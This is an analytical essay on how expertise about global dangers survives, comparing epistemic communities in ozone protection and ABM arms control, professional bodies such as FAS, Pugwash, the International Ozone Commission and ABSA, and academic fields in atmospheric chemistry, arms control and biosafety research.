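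Britain shows that good scientists are not enough to win a government's support for controls. The British Antarctic Survey made the most important observation of the decade, but the government went on opposing strong controls. In 1985, according to Benedick, it even stopped funding the Antarctic research. The US Chemical Manufacturers Association, which also opposed controls, replaced the money because its members needed to know what the research would find. Farman had the evidence but no equivalent of Watson or Benedick inside the government. This supports Haas's view that holding the right government posts matters, though it also suggests that the posts may matter more than the scientific consensus.

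In *Ozone Discourses* (1994), the political scientist Karen Litfin argues that the decisive people in the ozone negotiations were "knowledge brokers", many of them middle-ranking officials, who selected and framed the scientific findings for those in charge. American and European negotiators had access to the same assessment but disagreed about what action it called for.

Some of Haas's own material supports this. Scientists knew of at least 240 chemical and light-driven reactions in the stratosphere, but most models used about 150 or fewer. Assumptions about future emissions mattered even more. If CFC emissions grew by 2.5 per cent a year, the projected damage to public health was 90 per cent greater than if they grew by 1.2 per cent. The growth rate was a guess about the economy rather than a finding of atmospheric chemistry, and whoever chose it could make the danger look much larger or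 smaller.

Haas could fairly reply that interpretation is already part of the theory, and that officials who frame the science may be members of the community. He would still have to concede that, if the same science was compatible with both the American and the European positions, the consensus cannot by itself explain why governments chose a 50 per cent cut. The brokers still depended on the scientists, because without the 1974 hypothesis they would have had nothing to frame.

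*Transnational Policy Networks and the Role of Advocacy Scientists* (Grundmann 2002) gives more credit to scientists who campaigned openly and to the network of activists, officials and journalists around them. Grundmann argues that the joint assessments made controls look legitimate, but that there is better evidence that rising public concern drove the decision. The United States lobbied through its embassies and sent scientists abroad to make the case. American environmental groups were so effective in Britain that in April 1987 the British government asked the State Department to restrain them.

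Grundmann also compares press coverage in the weeks before the Montreal signing, when the *New York Times* alone ran eight articles on the subject and the German press ran only two. Grundmann presents this as evidence that governments are active where public expectations are high. But West Germany fits this pattern poorly, because it was already working towards eliminating CFCs by 2000, according to a May 1987 *Nature* article cited in *Banning chlorofluorocarbons*. A few weeks of newspaper articles may be too small a sample to measure public concern.

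Climate change is a more serious challenge to Haas's argument. In 1988 governments set up the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), and its architects, including Watson, deliberately copied the single assessment that had worked for ozone. The panel produced a broad scientific consensus, yet the Kyoto Protocol of 1997 was weak and the United States withdrew from it. Grundmann thinks that everyone relied on the panel to do the persuading, so nobody ran the kind of campaign that had preceded the Montreal Protocol.

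Haas partly anticipated such failures. His introduction discusses John Ikenberry's study of the economists who planned the postwar monetary order, which found that experts could agree only in areas removed from the "political whirl". Cutting the use of fossil fuels threatens far more people's livelihoods than replacing CFCs did. Limiting the theory to less political issues makes it easier to defend but less useful, because governments might have dealt with a risk anyway if reducing it threatened few powerful interests.

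### Arms control and the ABM Treaty

Adler (1992) applies the same theory to nuclear weapons in *The emergence of cooperation*. Nobody had ever fought a war in which both sides had nuclear weapons, so leaders could not learn from experience how such a war might start. They relied instead on abstract theories and models. Adler argues that an American epistemic community supplied these and created the shared understanding on which arms control came to depend.

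The arms control community formed in the late 1950s at Harvard, MIT and the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked mainly for the US Air Force. The economist Thomas Schelling, one of its central figures, wrote *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961) with Morton Halperin. They treated arms control as a way to make war less likely, which did not always mean having fewer weapons.

They reasoned that if two countries can each destroy the other's missiles by attacking first, both have a reason to do so in a crisis, even if neither wants a war. If both are sure that enough of their weapons would survive to hit back, that temptation disappears. Missiles hidden in submarines are hard to destroy, so they make both countries safer.

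Missile defence looks much worse under this theory than common sense would suggest. A shield that could not stop a full attack might still stop the few missiles an enemy had left after being hit first. The enemy would therefore fear a first strike more and would build extra missiles to get through the shield, leaving both countries less safe at greater expense.

Members of the group moved into government when John Kennedy became president in 1961. Jerome Wiesner of MIT became the president's science adviser. Two Harvard professors also joined, Carl Kaysen at the White House and John McNaughton at the Pentagon. American scientists also discussed these ideas with Soviet colleagues at the Pugwash conferences, which had brought together researchers from both blocs since 1957. A smaller study group continued these discussions during the 1960s. Some of the Soviet participants had access to Soviet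 leaders.

The Soviet government was slow to agree. At a summit in Glassboro, New Jersey, in June 1967, the US defence secretary, Robert McNamara, told the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, that missile defences would speed up the arms race. Kosygin replied angrily that defence was moral and attack was not. Five years later the two countries signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which limited each country to two defended sites, with 100 interceptor missiles at each site. In 1974 they reduced the limit to one site each.

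Adler's explanation fits the change in the Soviet position, but so does a simpler one. In August 1969 the US Senate approved a missile defence system called Safeguard by a single vote. Soviet leaders could now expect to compete against a richer country with better electronics, and a treaty would spare them that. They could want such a treaty without accepting Schelling's theory. Contacts between scientists may have helped them see a ban as a reasonable bargain rather than a trick, and this smaller claim is more believable than Adler's.

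The American experts were also less united than a strict reading of Haas requires. Albert Wohlstetter, whose work at RAND had drawn attention to the danger of a surprise attack, testified in favour of Safeguard. Donald Brennan, who had edited one of the founding collections of essays on arms control, also supported missile defence and attacked reliance on "mutual assured destruction". Both came from the group that had developed the theory and knew the models well. They disagreed with their colleagues about what the models implied, and Brennan also disagreed about whether it was right to leave a population undefended.

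### What became of the arms control consensus

The treaty lasted thirty years. It survived President Reagan's 1983 proposal for a defence against Soviet missiles, partly because Congress and America's allies resisted attempts to reinterpret it. After the Cold War, many of the same scientists and strategists turned to joint projects with Russia. *Hard Problems, Soft Answers*, a thesis on these projects, finds that many eventually faltered and notes that other researchers have often blamed high-level politics and changing national interests.

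President George W. Bush took the United States out of the ABM Treaty in June 2002, arguing that the country needed protection from states such as North Korea and that Russia was no longer an enemy. Most arms control specialists objected, but they no longer held the posts from which their predecessors had shaped policy. In January 2025 President Trump ordered work on a nationwide missile shield against both major and small powers, which is almost exactly what the founders of the field had warned against.

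It is harder to say whether events have proved the founders right. Their theory implied that ending the treaty would restart the arms race, but in May 2002, after announcing its withdrawal, the United States agreed with Russia to cut both countries' deployed strategic warheads by about two thirds. In 2018 Vladimir Putin presented several new nuclear weapons designed to get past missile defences and described them as a response to the American withdrawal. This looks like the reaction the theory predicted, but it came sixteen years after the withdrawal, and Russia might have built new weapons in any case.

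Defenders of the theory can argue that the American system had only a few dozen interceptors, too few to threaten Russia's ability to retaliate. They may well be right, but then the withdrawal was a poor test of the theory, and arms control experts have had few better ones. Ozone scientists, by contrast, could test their theories by flying an aircraft into the Antarctic stratosphere.

### Why so few studies test the theory properly

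Haas set a demanding standard of proof. A researcher should establish who belongs to a community and what they believe, follow what they did, and identify the policies governments would otherwise have chosen. The researcher should also compare countries where the community was active with countries where it was not, and cover the years before and after.

Few have done this. Dunlop counted 638 works, from 54 disciplines, that cited Haas's introduction, but most used the term only loosely. Cross (2013), in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, found that the idea had hardly developed since 1992 and that most studies looked only at groups of scientists and only at single cases. A single case is a weak test of influence, and survivorship bias can weaken it further.

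Rival groups of experts are a particular difficulty. Dunlop's own research on growth hormones in cattle found that European and American experts read the same evidence differently, and that each side's interpretation served to justify its own government's policy. In South Africa, a "counter-epistemic community" offered a fundamentally different account of AIDS and proposed radically different policies. If governments can choose between experts in this way, expert agreement could as easily result from policy as cause it. A survey of nuclear scientists in the United States and Europe also found that their policy preferences varied by country and by whether they were on the political left or right.

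Haas conceded in 1992 that social background affects technical advice, but denied that it determines it. His best example is the atmospheric scientists at a chemical company who stood by their findings against the company's immediate economic interests. However, one scientist who worked with an environmental organisation told Haas that the opponents of CFC controls were "Martians … with a different standard of values". In theory, an epistemic community disagrees with its opponents about evidence, but this scientist complained about their values, as a campaigner might.

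Dunlop adds, in the theory's favour, that experts may do their most important work years before a decision, while they are still forming a consensus and gaining access to officials. A study that looks only at the final negotiations will miss this work. A study of ozone protection would therefore need to look closely at the years around 1980, when there was little public pressure and Watson was starting to combine the reports.

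### Expertise, independence and influence

Both communities had plenty of expertise, but an epistemic community doesn't enroll students or pay salaries, so neither could train and employ its own successors. Ozone research continued after its founders moved on, as Watson did to climate change, because universities trained chemists and NASA employed them.

The ozone scientists showed their independence by contradicting the world's largest CFC producer for more than a decade, and Farman's group published a result inconvenient for the British government. Members of a community who take official posts are more exposed, because the sponsor can take back the posts that give the community its influence. Several former presidential science advisers and some serving members of the President's Science Advisory Committee publicly opposed Safeguard, and President Nixon abolished the committee in 1973.

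The greatest strength of epistemic communities is their influence. Experts can trace the Montreal Protocol's restrictions on particular chemicals directly to the 1974 hypothesis, while the nuclear campaigns have no comparably clear link to any treaty except perhaps the test ban. The influence of Schelling's ideas on the ABM Treaty is less certain but plausible. In both cases, a few dozen people appear to have achieved more than their numbers would suggest.

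In neither case did a community last twenty years without organisations to support it. Before 1987 the ozone scientists depended on NASA and the universities, and afterwards the Montreal Protocol gave them a permanent role on its expert panels. The ABM Treaty preserved the nuclear strategists' conclusion and had a commission to deal with compliance questions. But it had no scientific panel to employ the next generation of strategists and keep checking whether the reasoning behind the treaty still held.

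## Professional societies and scientists' associations

Scientists who want an organisation that will outlast their own careers can found one without waiting for a government or a university. One kind is the occupational society, which trains and certifies people who do a particular job and sets standards for their work. Another is the scientists' association, which forms out of alarm about a public danger and whose members may have little else in common. People confuse the two because both have members, publications and annual conferences.

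ABSA International and the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) get their money from different sources. ABSA, which began in 1984 as the American Biological Safety Association, is the occupational society for people who run laboratory safety programmes. US tax law treats it as a "business league", like a chamber of commerce. It earned 98.5 per cent of its 2024 revenue by selling services and reported no donations from 2011 onwards, according to ProPublica's *American Biological Safety Association*, a summary of its tax filings. FAS, which veterans of the atomic bomb project founded in 1945, is a charity. It got 97.4 per cent of its 2024 revenue from gifts and grants, according to ProPublica's *Federation Of American Scientists*.

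A professional society can survive public indifference to laboratory safety because its members still need courses and certificates, though their employers may dislike what it says in public. A scientists' association can take any public position its donors will fund, but it must persuade them to keep giving whenever the danger drops out of the news.

The Pugwash Conferences, which bring together scientists from mutually hostile countries, are a scientists' association without formal members. The International Ozone Commission, a small body of elected researchers, is harder to classify because it maintains standards in its field, as a professional society would, but does not certify anyone.

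| | FAS | Pugwash | International Ozone Commission | ABSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founded | 1945 | 1957 | 1948 | 1984 |
| Size or money over time | Nearly 2,500 members in 1948; budget of $7,000 in 1969 and $3 million in 2004; revenue of $29.4 million in 2024 | 22 scientists at the first conference; 180 people at the 2025 one | About 30 members; 275 people at its 1980 symposium, nearly 500 in 1988, about 260 in 2024 | Revenue of $1.7 million in 2011, $1.4 million in 2020 and $2.6 million in 2024 |
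| Main product | Public information on nuclear forces and science policy | Private meetings across political divides | Calibrated measurements and a symposium every four years | Training, certificates, a journal and a conference |
| Clearest influence | A share in the 1946 law on civilian control of atomic energy | A 1962 proposal on detecting nuclear tests, which Khrushchev took up | The records behind the 1988 finding that ozone was declining over the northern hemisphere | Members' work on a ventilation standard for high-containment laboratories |
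| Condition in 2025–26 | Rich, and mostly busy with newer subjects | Active, with a new secretary general | Active, with officers elected until 2028 | Active, after a deficit in 2024 |

### The Federation of American Scientists

Briggle's *Federation of American Scientists* reports that about 90 per cent of the scientists on the bomb project supported the Federation's aims. The Federation's own *Our History* describes the organisation as "instrumental" in the 1946 law on civilian control of atomic energy, but Briggle thinks its role in the law is hard to assess.

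The Federation then almost disappeared, shrinking from about thirty local chapters in the 1950s to two by 1970. Its members spent the McCarthy years defending scientists' civil liberties and gradually lost influence over policy. When the government judged J. Robert Oppenheimer, the bomb project's best-known physicist, to be a security risk, it damaged the standing of every scientist who spoke about weapons. The government was also hiring more scientists, who could now make their case from inside it.

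Jeremy Stone became president of the Federation that year and was its only member of staff for the next five years. He closed down the chapter system, wrote a monthly newsletter and increased the membership by 450 per cent between 1970 and 1974. The Boston chapter, which called itself the Union of Concerned Scientists, carried on independently. Stone revived an organisation that thousands of scientists had let decline, and it could easily have ended if he had taken a different job.

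By the mid-1980s the Federation relied more on professional staff than on famous scientists. In 2004, members' dues provided only $125,000 of its $3 million budget, and foundations provided about two thirds. Grantable's *Federation of American Scientists* lists $53.7 million in grants from 56 funders between 2020 and 2024. The Walton Family Foundation gave about a third of this, so many people could lose their jobs if one foundation changed its mind. The Federation also spent $7.19 million of federal money in 2025, according to ProcurementExpress' *Federation of American Scientists*.

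Much of the new money pays for work on subjects other than nuclear weapons. In 2018 the Federation widened its work to science and technology policy as a whole, and in January 2025 it published a federal policy agenda on extreme heat. It still produces the Nuclear Notebook, a series of estimates of the world's nuclear forces. But its total spending rose from $1.2 million in 2018 to $27.2 million in 2024, so nuclear weapons probably get a much smaller share of its attention than they did in 2018. The Federation's income is therefore a poor measure of the health of independent nuclear research.

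### Pugwash and the back channel

In 1955 Bertrand Russell, Albert Einstein and nine other intellectuals signed a manifesto warning that nuclear war could end the human race. Two years later, 22 scientists from both sides of the Cold War met in the Canadian village of Pugwash. People attend the Pugwash conferences in a personal capacity, a rule the organization kept in the charter it adopted in April (Pugwash, 2026).

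This rule makes the meetings useful to governments. A physicist can suggest a compromise over dinner without committing anyone, then tell officials at home how the other side reacted. If a diplomat suggested the same compromise, it would be an offer, and the other side could accept the concession and ask for another.

A dispute over inspections was holding up the test ban. In September 1962, at a Pugwash conference in London, American and Soviet scientists suggested placing sealed automatic seismometers, soon known as "black boxes", in each other's countries. The instruments would help tell underground explosions from earthquakes, so fewer foreign inspectors would need to visit. Khrushchev offered Kennedy a version of the idea that December.

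The best-documented proposal from the private Pugwash conferences was to use sealed automatic seismic stations to monitor a ban on underground nuclear tests. It reached both Kennedy and Khrushchev within only three months. But the Americans did not accept that a few stations could replace most inspections, and the 1963 treaty avoided the problem by leaving underground tests out of the ban. Pugwash may still have helped by convincing each side that the other was serious, but that is much harder to trace.

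The ABM case is similar. At a Pugwash conference in Udaipur, India, in early 1964, the American physicists Jack Ruina and Murray Gell-Mann made the same argument against missile defences that McNamara put to Kosygin three years later. Most of their Soviet colleagues were unpersuaded, as Kosygin was later. Such conversations may have slowly changed Soviet minds, but some of the Americans who attended Pugwash also advised their own government, so the argument would probably have reached Moscow through official talks anyway.

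Soviet scientists could attend only with their government's permission. This made them poor independent critics but good messengers, since the Americans could assume that their own remarks would reach someone in Moscow.

Pugwash is still trying to do the same job. In May 2025 its leaders travelled to Tehran for meetings on Iran's nuclear programme (British Pugwash, 2026). The next month Israel, and then the United States, attacked Iranian nuclear facilities. No one could fairly expect a few visiting scientists to prevent a war, and access to one government is of limited use when another has decided to attack it.

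### The International Ozone Commission

The International Ozone Commission had been working on ozone for a quarter of a century before anyone warned that CFCs might destroy it. Its first president, the Oxford physicist Gordon Dobson, had designed the standard instrument for measuring ozone from the ground. Bojkov, the commission's secretary from 1984 to 2000, writes in *History of IO3C* that Dobson and Charles Normand, the secretary at the time, personally supervised the production, calibration and distribution of these instruments. Before 1951, fewer than a dozen stations had at least three years of measurements. By the start of the International Geophysical Year in 1957, 32 stations were reporting, and by the late 1960s about 100 were.

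Calibration is dull work, but slow changes can't be detected without it. Between 1969 and 1986, average ozone over much of the northern hemisphere fell by only 1.7 to 3.0 per cent. An instrument that drifted by the same amount could hide the loss or show a false one. Commission members helped correct the old station records for the panel that reported this decline, and the panel's report helped change DuPont's mind in March 1988. The commission can reasonably claim to have influenced DuPont, though it shares the credit with WMO, which has sponsored instrument comparisons since 1956.

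The commission's experts also missed the ozone hole. At its 1984 symposium in Greece, the Japanese scientist Shigeru Chubachi presented Antarctic measurements showing a steep fall in ozone in the spring of 1982. More than 200 scientists attended, but the result went unnoticed until Farman's group published its own the next year. Bojkov suggests that everyone expected losses at about 40 kilometres, whereas Chubachi had found them at much lower altitudes. Their models also treated polar ozone as almost inert in winter and early spring. Specialists who share the same models can overlook a result that an outsider might have asked about.

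The commission seldom addresses governments. In 1980 its members prepared a letter to Australia's science minister because the country's ozone measurements were at risk of being ended. In 1988 it issued a public statement that people had harmed the ozone layer, but governments had already signed the Montreal Protocol.

Under the International Ozone Commission's rules, members elect their successors to four-year terms and normally leave after two. At the 2024 Quadrennial Ozone Symposium, they chose a new president, Irina Petropavlovskikh, and other officers to serve until 2028 (NASA, *Summary of the 2024 Quadrennial Ozone Symposium*). The symposium papers feed into the scientific assessments for the Montreal Protocol. In *World Ozone Day 2026* (2026), the commission expected the next assessment by the end of that year.

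### What biosafety certification can and cannot do

ABSA offers two credentials. To become a Registered Biosafety Professional, an applicant must satisfy a board about education and experience. A Certified Biological Safety Professional must also pass a written exam. Holders have to keep earning points, for example by taking courses or quizzes, and can be refused renewal. In one quarter of 2026, a board turned down five of the 73 renewals it reviewed, according to ABSA International's *ABSA Update* (2026).

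Laboratories benefit mainly from having a safety officer who knows how to match precautions to an experiment and can get help with an unfamiliar one. Many of these officers have few colleagues who do the same work. One member quoted by ABSA International reports no longer feeling "alone" in biosafety and being able to settle almost any question with a call or an email. Another credits the society with a chance to work on a US standard for checking the ventilation of high-containment laboratories. These testimonials come from the society's own website, but one would expect such a body to influence technical standards.

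ABSA can refuse to renew a certificate, but it cannot inspect a laboratory, stop an experiment or make a university hire an ABSA-certified officer. NIH's guidelines require some institutions to appoint a biological safety officer but do not require that officer to hold ABSA's certificate. An officer who thinks an experiment is too dangerous has to persuade the employer or find a regulator with the power to intervene.

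It is also unclear how much certification reduces accidents. The United States has no general register of laboratory accidents, so researchers cannot easily compare laboratories with and without certified staff. Even if they could, the comparison could mislead, because careful institutions may be more likely to hire certified people.

Relying on fees has its own risks. ABSA's revenue fell by 35 per cent in 2020, probably because the pandemic stopped people from attending conferences and courses. Revenue recovered, but in 2024 the society spent $428,000 more than it earned and had $1.4 million left in net assets. It depends on volunteers for much of its technical work, and in 2026 it had to set up a task force to plan how to keep its database of dangerous organisms up to date.

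### How employers limit what members say

ABSA expects its members to provide information about risks to workers and the environment, and also to keep their services confidential. These duties conflict when an employer ignores a warning. A biosafety officer who goes to the press might lose the job even if the danger is real, and the society has no power to prevent this.

ABSA itself is in a similar position because it sells memberships to companies, government agencies and universities, and firms that supply laboratories sponsor its conference. A public campaign against a careless university would offend its funders. ABSA does comment on policy, including NIH's current effort to modernise biosafety rules, but this carries much less risk than accusing a member's employer of negligence.

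The Federation faced pressure from employers from the beginning. Ernest Lawrence, who ran the radiation laboratory at Berkeley, discouraged scientists from joining organisations with non-scientific aims. Hiring its own staff freed the Federation from this kind of pressure, but made it depend on donors instead. Pugwash takes grants from governments as well as foundations, but government money has not kept it out of political disputes. In early 2026 it issued statements on the attacks on Venezuela and Iran.

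Many members of the ozone commission work for agencies such as NASA and national weather services. They can recommend that a measuring station stay open, but their employers decide whether to pay for it. The commission defended its independence in 1988 by passing a resolution against a plan to merge it with other commissions, but that dispute was among scientists, and governments had little stake in it.

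### Does avoiding controversy preserve expertise?

At first sight, ABSA and the ozone commission seem to have kept their expertise better than the Federation and Pugwash, which would support the view that societies do this best by staying out of politics. The commission has maintained its technical work for 78 years, and ABSA has trained and examined biosafety staff for about 40. The Federation lost nearly all its capacity within 25 years of its founding.

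However, the timing of the Federation's collapse does not fit this explanation well. The Federation shrank while its members were lowering their ambitions and asking for less influence over policy, and it recovered under a president who wanted more. Controversy can attract members as well as frighten them away. The Federation's later staff also built expertise on nuclear arsenals while it continued to criticise government secrecy.

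Expertise seems to last when someone regularly needs the results. Laboratories need trained safety staff, ozone researchers need instruments that give consistent readings, and people who debate nuclear weapons need to know how many there are. Pugwash has less technical work of this kind to pass on. It has kept people meeting since 1957, but it relies on universities and governments for their expertise.

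The ozone commission did not lose influence by avoiding controversy either. Its measurements were more useful to advocates of CFC controls because the people who made them had not spent years demanding a ban. This worked because others, such as Rowland and the American environmental groups, were willing to campaign. ABSA has probably lost more influence through its caution. Biosafety has had nothing like the public pressure that CFCs attracted, and when a laboratory's own safety officers keep quiet about a hazard, outsiders may never hear of it.

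## Academic disciplines

Professional societies can examine their members, but most members learned their science at a university. Universities are also good at replacing experts as they retire, which campaigns and epistemic communities do badly.

### How a discipline replaces its experts

A professor takes on doctoral students, who learn the field by doing research in it. They publish their results in journals that other professors edit, and universities consider those publications when hiring. Some students become professors and take on students of their own. This can continue for generations without any government or donor deciding that it should, as long as universities keep paying for the posts.

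Teaching pays for many of the academics who work on these risks. A chemistry department has future doctors and engineers to teach every year, so the university usually replaces a chemist who retires, even when research money is short. The new chemist can then spend half the week studying the ozone layer. A specialist in inspecting nuclear warheads may teach one optional course, which the university could drop without much complaint.

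Professors with tenure, a permanent post that a university can end only in unusual circumstances such as serious misconduct, can antagonise powerful people with little risk of losing their jobs. In 1969 the Nixon White House blocked the appointment of Franklin Long, a Cornell chemist, as head of the National Science Foundation because Long opposed missile defence. Long still had his job at Cornell and founded a peace studies programme there the next year. But tenure does not protect a field of research, because the university can give a professor's post to another field when the professor retires. Researchers on short contracts do not have the protection of tenure.

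Academic careers can also draw people away from useful questions. A study of whether two pairs of gloves prevent more infections than one could help thousands of laboratories, but a young microbiologist would probably gain more professionally by publishing on how a virus enters cells. Casagrande (2019), in *Federal Funding for Biosafety Research Is Critically Needed*, calls publications the "currency of academic science". Researchers often see biosafety as something they have to do before they can run the experiments that will advance their careers.

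### Atmospheric chemistry and the aircraft nobody built

Chemists had reasons to study the air long before anyone worried about CFCs. Sydney Chapman explained in 1930 how sunlight creates and destroys ozone, and by the 1950s others were working out how car exhaust turned into smog over Los Angeles. Weather services, space agencies and air pollution authorities all had some use for the results.

In 1970 Paul Crutzen showed that nitrogen oxides could destroy ozone without being used up, so a small amount does a lot of damage. The next year Harold Johnston, a chemist at Berkeley, calculated that the exhaust from a large fleet of supersonic airliners could seriously thin the ozone layer. Congress had already stopped funding the American supersonic airliner, but the government still wanted to know what high-altitude flight would do to the atmosphere. The Department of Transportation's Climatic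 Impact Assessment Program spent about $20 million on the question between 1971 and 1974. Hundreds of scientists measured reaction rates in laboratories, sampled the stratosphere and built computer models of its chemistry.

The aircraft study prepared researchers well for the CFC problem, although nobody had planned it that way. Molina and Rowland took their calculations to Johnston before they published in 1974. Other researchers could then add chlorine to the models they had built for nitrogen oxides, and they already had much of the equipment needed to check the answer. Without the aircraft study, the same work would probably have started several years later.

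The field's second generation included Neil Harris, a doctoral student of Rowland's in the chemistry department at Irvine. Harris's first project was unsuccessful. The next one, Harris recalled in an oral history interview (Brysse's *Neil Harris*, 2009), started from the ozone record at Arosa in Switzerland, which goes back to 1926. Harris compared each month's average before and after 1970 and found a seasonal pattern, with the greatest losses in winter. Earlier studies had missed this partly because they averaged the whole year and gave less weight to the winter months, when readings vary more.

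Harris then copied the figures for other stations by hand and went to the social scientists for statistical software. The analysis became the section on ground stations in the 1988 panel report that helped change DuPont's position, and it later made up most of Harris's thesis.

That thesis relied on work that would have been hard to build an academic career on. Walter Komhyr, a government scientist at what became NOAA, had been keeping the standard American ozone instrument accurate since 1963, when the public had no interest in the subject. His first account of this work to the panel was not very clear, but it worried the NASA scientists enough that they checked their satellite instrument and found that one of its parts was degrading. At a later meeting, Komhyr spent about an hour going through the calibrations, and nobody could find a mistake in them.

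New researchers also seem to have kept replacing those who left the field. The main ozone symposium drew nearly as many people in 2024 as in 1980, and most of the 1980 participants must have retired by now.

### Arms control and its few donors

Technical arms control is a much smaller field. Its physicists and engineers work on problems such as estimating how much plutonium a country has made, or confirming that a warhead is real without learning how to build one. In 1973 the Ford Foundation funded arms control research and teaching at several universities, including Harvard and MIT, partly because the experts of the Second World War generation had no obvious successors.

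The Princeton programme began when Frank von Hippel, a particle physicist, met another researcher with similar interests in 1974 (Princeton University, 2025). *Training Scientists for the Long, Global Struggle Against Nuclear Weapons* (Mian and Von Hippel, 2023) describes how the programme brings new researchers into the field. It trains doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers, some of whom have founded similar programmes elsewhere. It has edited a peer-reviewed journal since 1989 and now runs a school for young scientists that it helped to found with a Moscow institute. These are most of the parts of a discipline, but they are maintained by one group at one university, which had received more than $18 million from the MacArthur Foundation since 2001.

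In the early 2000s the MacArthur Foundation tried to make such work less dependent on grants. It offered to fund university posts for scientists in security policy if the universities would later pay for the posts themselves. The first round included $1.35 million each for Princeton and the University of Illinois, according to Physics Today's *MacArthur Pumps Funds into Science Policy Positions*. This was sensible because a university is more likely to refill an established post than to replace a researcher whose grant has run out.

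Meanwhile, other donors were leaving. The number of foundations making grants in international security fell from 75 in 1984 to 25 in 1994, according to figures quoted in *Reclaiming Relevance* (Persbo and Seyle 2025). MacArthur announced its withdrawal in 2021, made about $30 million in final grants, and closed the programme in 2024. The foundation explained in *Nuclear Challenges* that it saw no "line-of-sight" from its grants to its goals, one of which was an international agreement on weapons-usable material by 2030. A funder applying that standard would leave the field whenever governments stopped negotiating, which is when independent experts most need donors.

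It is hard to say how much money the field lost. Toma (2022), in *The Changing Landscape of Nuclear Security Philanthropy*, used a database run by a network of peace and security funders. The yearly totals in a forecasting question, *What will be the level of philanthropic funding for nuclear issues*, come from the same network's funding map. Founders Pledge's *Global Catastrophic Nuclear Risk* estimates how much funding would remain after the withdrawal. The newest amounts come from Carnegie Corporation of New York's *$8.2 Million in Grants to Reduce Nuclear Dangers Awarded by Carnegie Corporation* (2026).

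| Period | Philanthropic money for nuclear issues | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Before MacArthur left | About $47 million a year, of which MacArthur gave about $15 million | Toma |
| Single years | $83.7 million in 2018, $49.8 million in 2019, $33.5 million in 2020, $27.2 million in 2021 | *What will be the level of philanthropic funding for nuclear issues* |
| After MacArthur left | About $30 million a year | Founders Pledge |
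| January 2026 | $8.2 million from Carnegie and its partners, in one round of 20 grants | Carnegie Corporation of New York |

The yearly totals fell by two thirds between 2018 and 2021, when MacArthur was still making grants, so its departure cannot explain the whole decline. Some of the swing may come from funders recording the full value of multi-year grants in the year they award them. An older estimate in GiveWell's *Nuclear Security* also put spending by the major American foundations at about $30 million a year. Funding may therefore have returned to an earlier level, although $30 million now pays for fewer people because of inflation.

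Carnegie is now the largest donor. About $2.4 million of its January round went to five universities, and Princeton received the largest single grant, $800,000. Carnegie's consortium with other funders received nearly 500 applications in its first round and awarded $5.4 million, though it saw more than $68 million worth of promising proposals, according to Longview Philanthropy's *Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund*.

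Toma predicted a "massive, potentially irreversible, brain drain". The evidence so far is more mixed. The MacArthur Foundation's *Nuclear Challenges Capstone Evaluation and Learning Synthesis* (2024), based on interviews with 68 people, reports that nearly half of ten core organisations found some replacement money. But the same people had led the field for decades, and a few grantees said that women and people of colour who had recently joined were the first to leave. Persbo and Seyle also see few new people coming in, and the policy institute Pacific Forum reports fewer openings for young specialists at universities and elsewhere. These are the impressions of people who know the field well, but none of these sources gives figures for the number of specialists, their ages or the posts that universities have left empty.

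### What biosafety researchers do not know

Biosafety has trained practitioners and a journal, but hardly anyone has the job of finding out which precautions work. This became obvious after 2014, when the US government paused funding for some experiments that could make viruses more dangerous. NIH hired the consultancy Gryphon Scientific to estimate the risks. Ritterson and Casagrande (2017), who worked on the estimate, explain in *Basic Scholarship in Biosafety Is Critically Needed To Reduce Risk* that human error mattered more than broken equipment. They judged that workers were about thirty times as likely to respond wrongly to an airflow alarm as the exhaust fan was to fail.

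One risk assessment of laboratory experiments could find only one source that had directly measured human error in biological laboratories, a study of bites suffered by veterinary technicians in Minnesota. The assessment had to take most of its error rates from aerospace and nuclear power, so it could show which experiments were riskier than others, but not how likely an accident was.

Casagrande blames a lack of funding. No federal agency was responsible for funding such research, and companies often paid for the little that existed in order to promote their own products. Without grants there were no data, and few scientists wanted to enter a field that had neither. Casagrande asked for $10 million a year, about 0.2 per cent of the budget of the NIH institute that funds most research on pathogens. Gryphon might have won some of that money, but reviewers with no connection to the firm have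 reached similar conclusions.

For *The Biosafety Research Road Map*, Blacksell, Dhawan and colleagues (2023) searched the literature on nine pathogens or groups of pathogens. They found little evidence on how often laboratories should recertify their safety cabinets, though most do it every year. They also questioned the rule that staff must shower when leaving some laboratories, and found no agreed order for taking off protective clothing. They described some of these practices as "folklore". The precautions may still work, but a laboratory with little money could be spending it on showers that don't protect anyone.

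The United States has had at least one clear chance to fund better evidence. In 2014 staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention tried to kill anthrax bacteria with an unvalidated method, and 75 colleagues were exposed, though none fell ill. After this and two other incidents, expert committees recommended 33 actions, including a programme of applied biosafety research that could have tested such methods. Haines and Gronvall (2023), in *Improving U.S. Biosafety and Biosecurity*, judged that the government had not carried out six of the 33 and had only partly carried out eleven, and that the research programme did not exist.

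Accident counts help only a little, because laboratories do not report every accident and nobody knows how often staff followed the procedures involved safely. *Biorisk Management in High-Containment Laboratories*, a review published in September 2026, cites 309 incidents between 2000 and 2021 and links 69.3 per cent of them to procedural errors by staff. Chatham House's *Documenting and reporting laboratory safety and security breaches* found the information inadequate even in well-resourced countries. In August 2026 NIH published a draft biosafety policy with templates for reporting incidents, according to its *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy* page. If laboratories use the templates, researchers will have better records to study, but they will still need funding for that work.

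### Would anyone study it if the danger were forgotten?

These three fields suggest the hypothesis that a field lasts when people would study its subject even if everyone forgot the danger. Chemists would want to understand the atmosphere even if CFCs were harmless, but very few people would study biosafety equipment such as gloves out of curiosity.

Arms control offers a small test of whether expertise is easier to sustain when it has other uses. Around 1960 the US Defense Department began paying for research on detecting underground nuclear tests and for a network of about 120 standardized seismograph stations. Seismologists also used the network's records to study earthquakes, and the data helped establish the theory of plate tectonics. Universities still train people who can tell an explosion from an earthquake, because they would train seismologists anyway. Warhead inspection has no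 comparable second use, and its specialists depend on grants.

The Princeton programme fits the hypothesis poorly. It has lasted more than fifty years, although few physicists would work on fissile material stockpiles out of curiosity. Carnegie has also funded nuclear work since 1983. If defenders of the hypothesis reply that these donors never forgot the danger, they concede that a few patient donors can replace general curiosity, at least in a small field.

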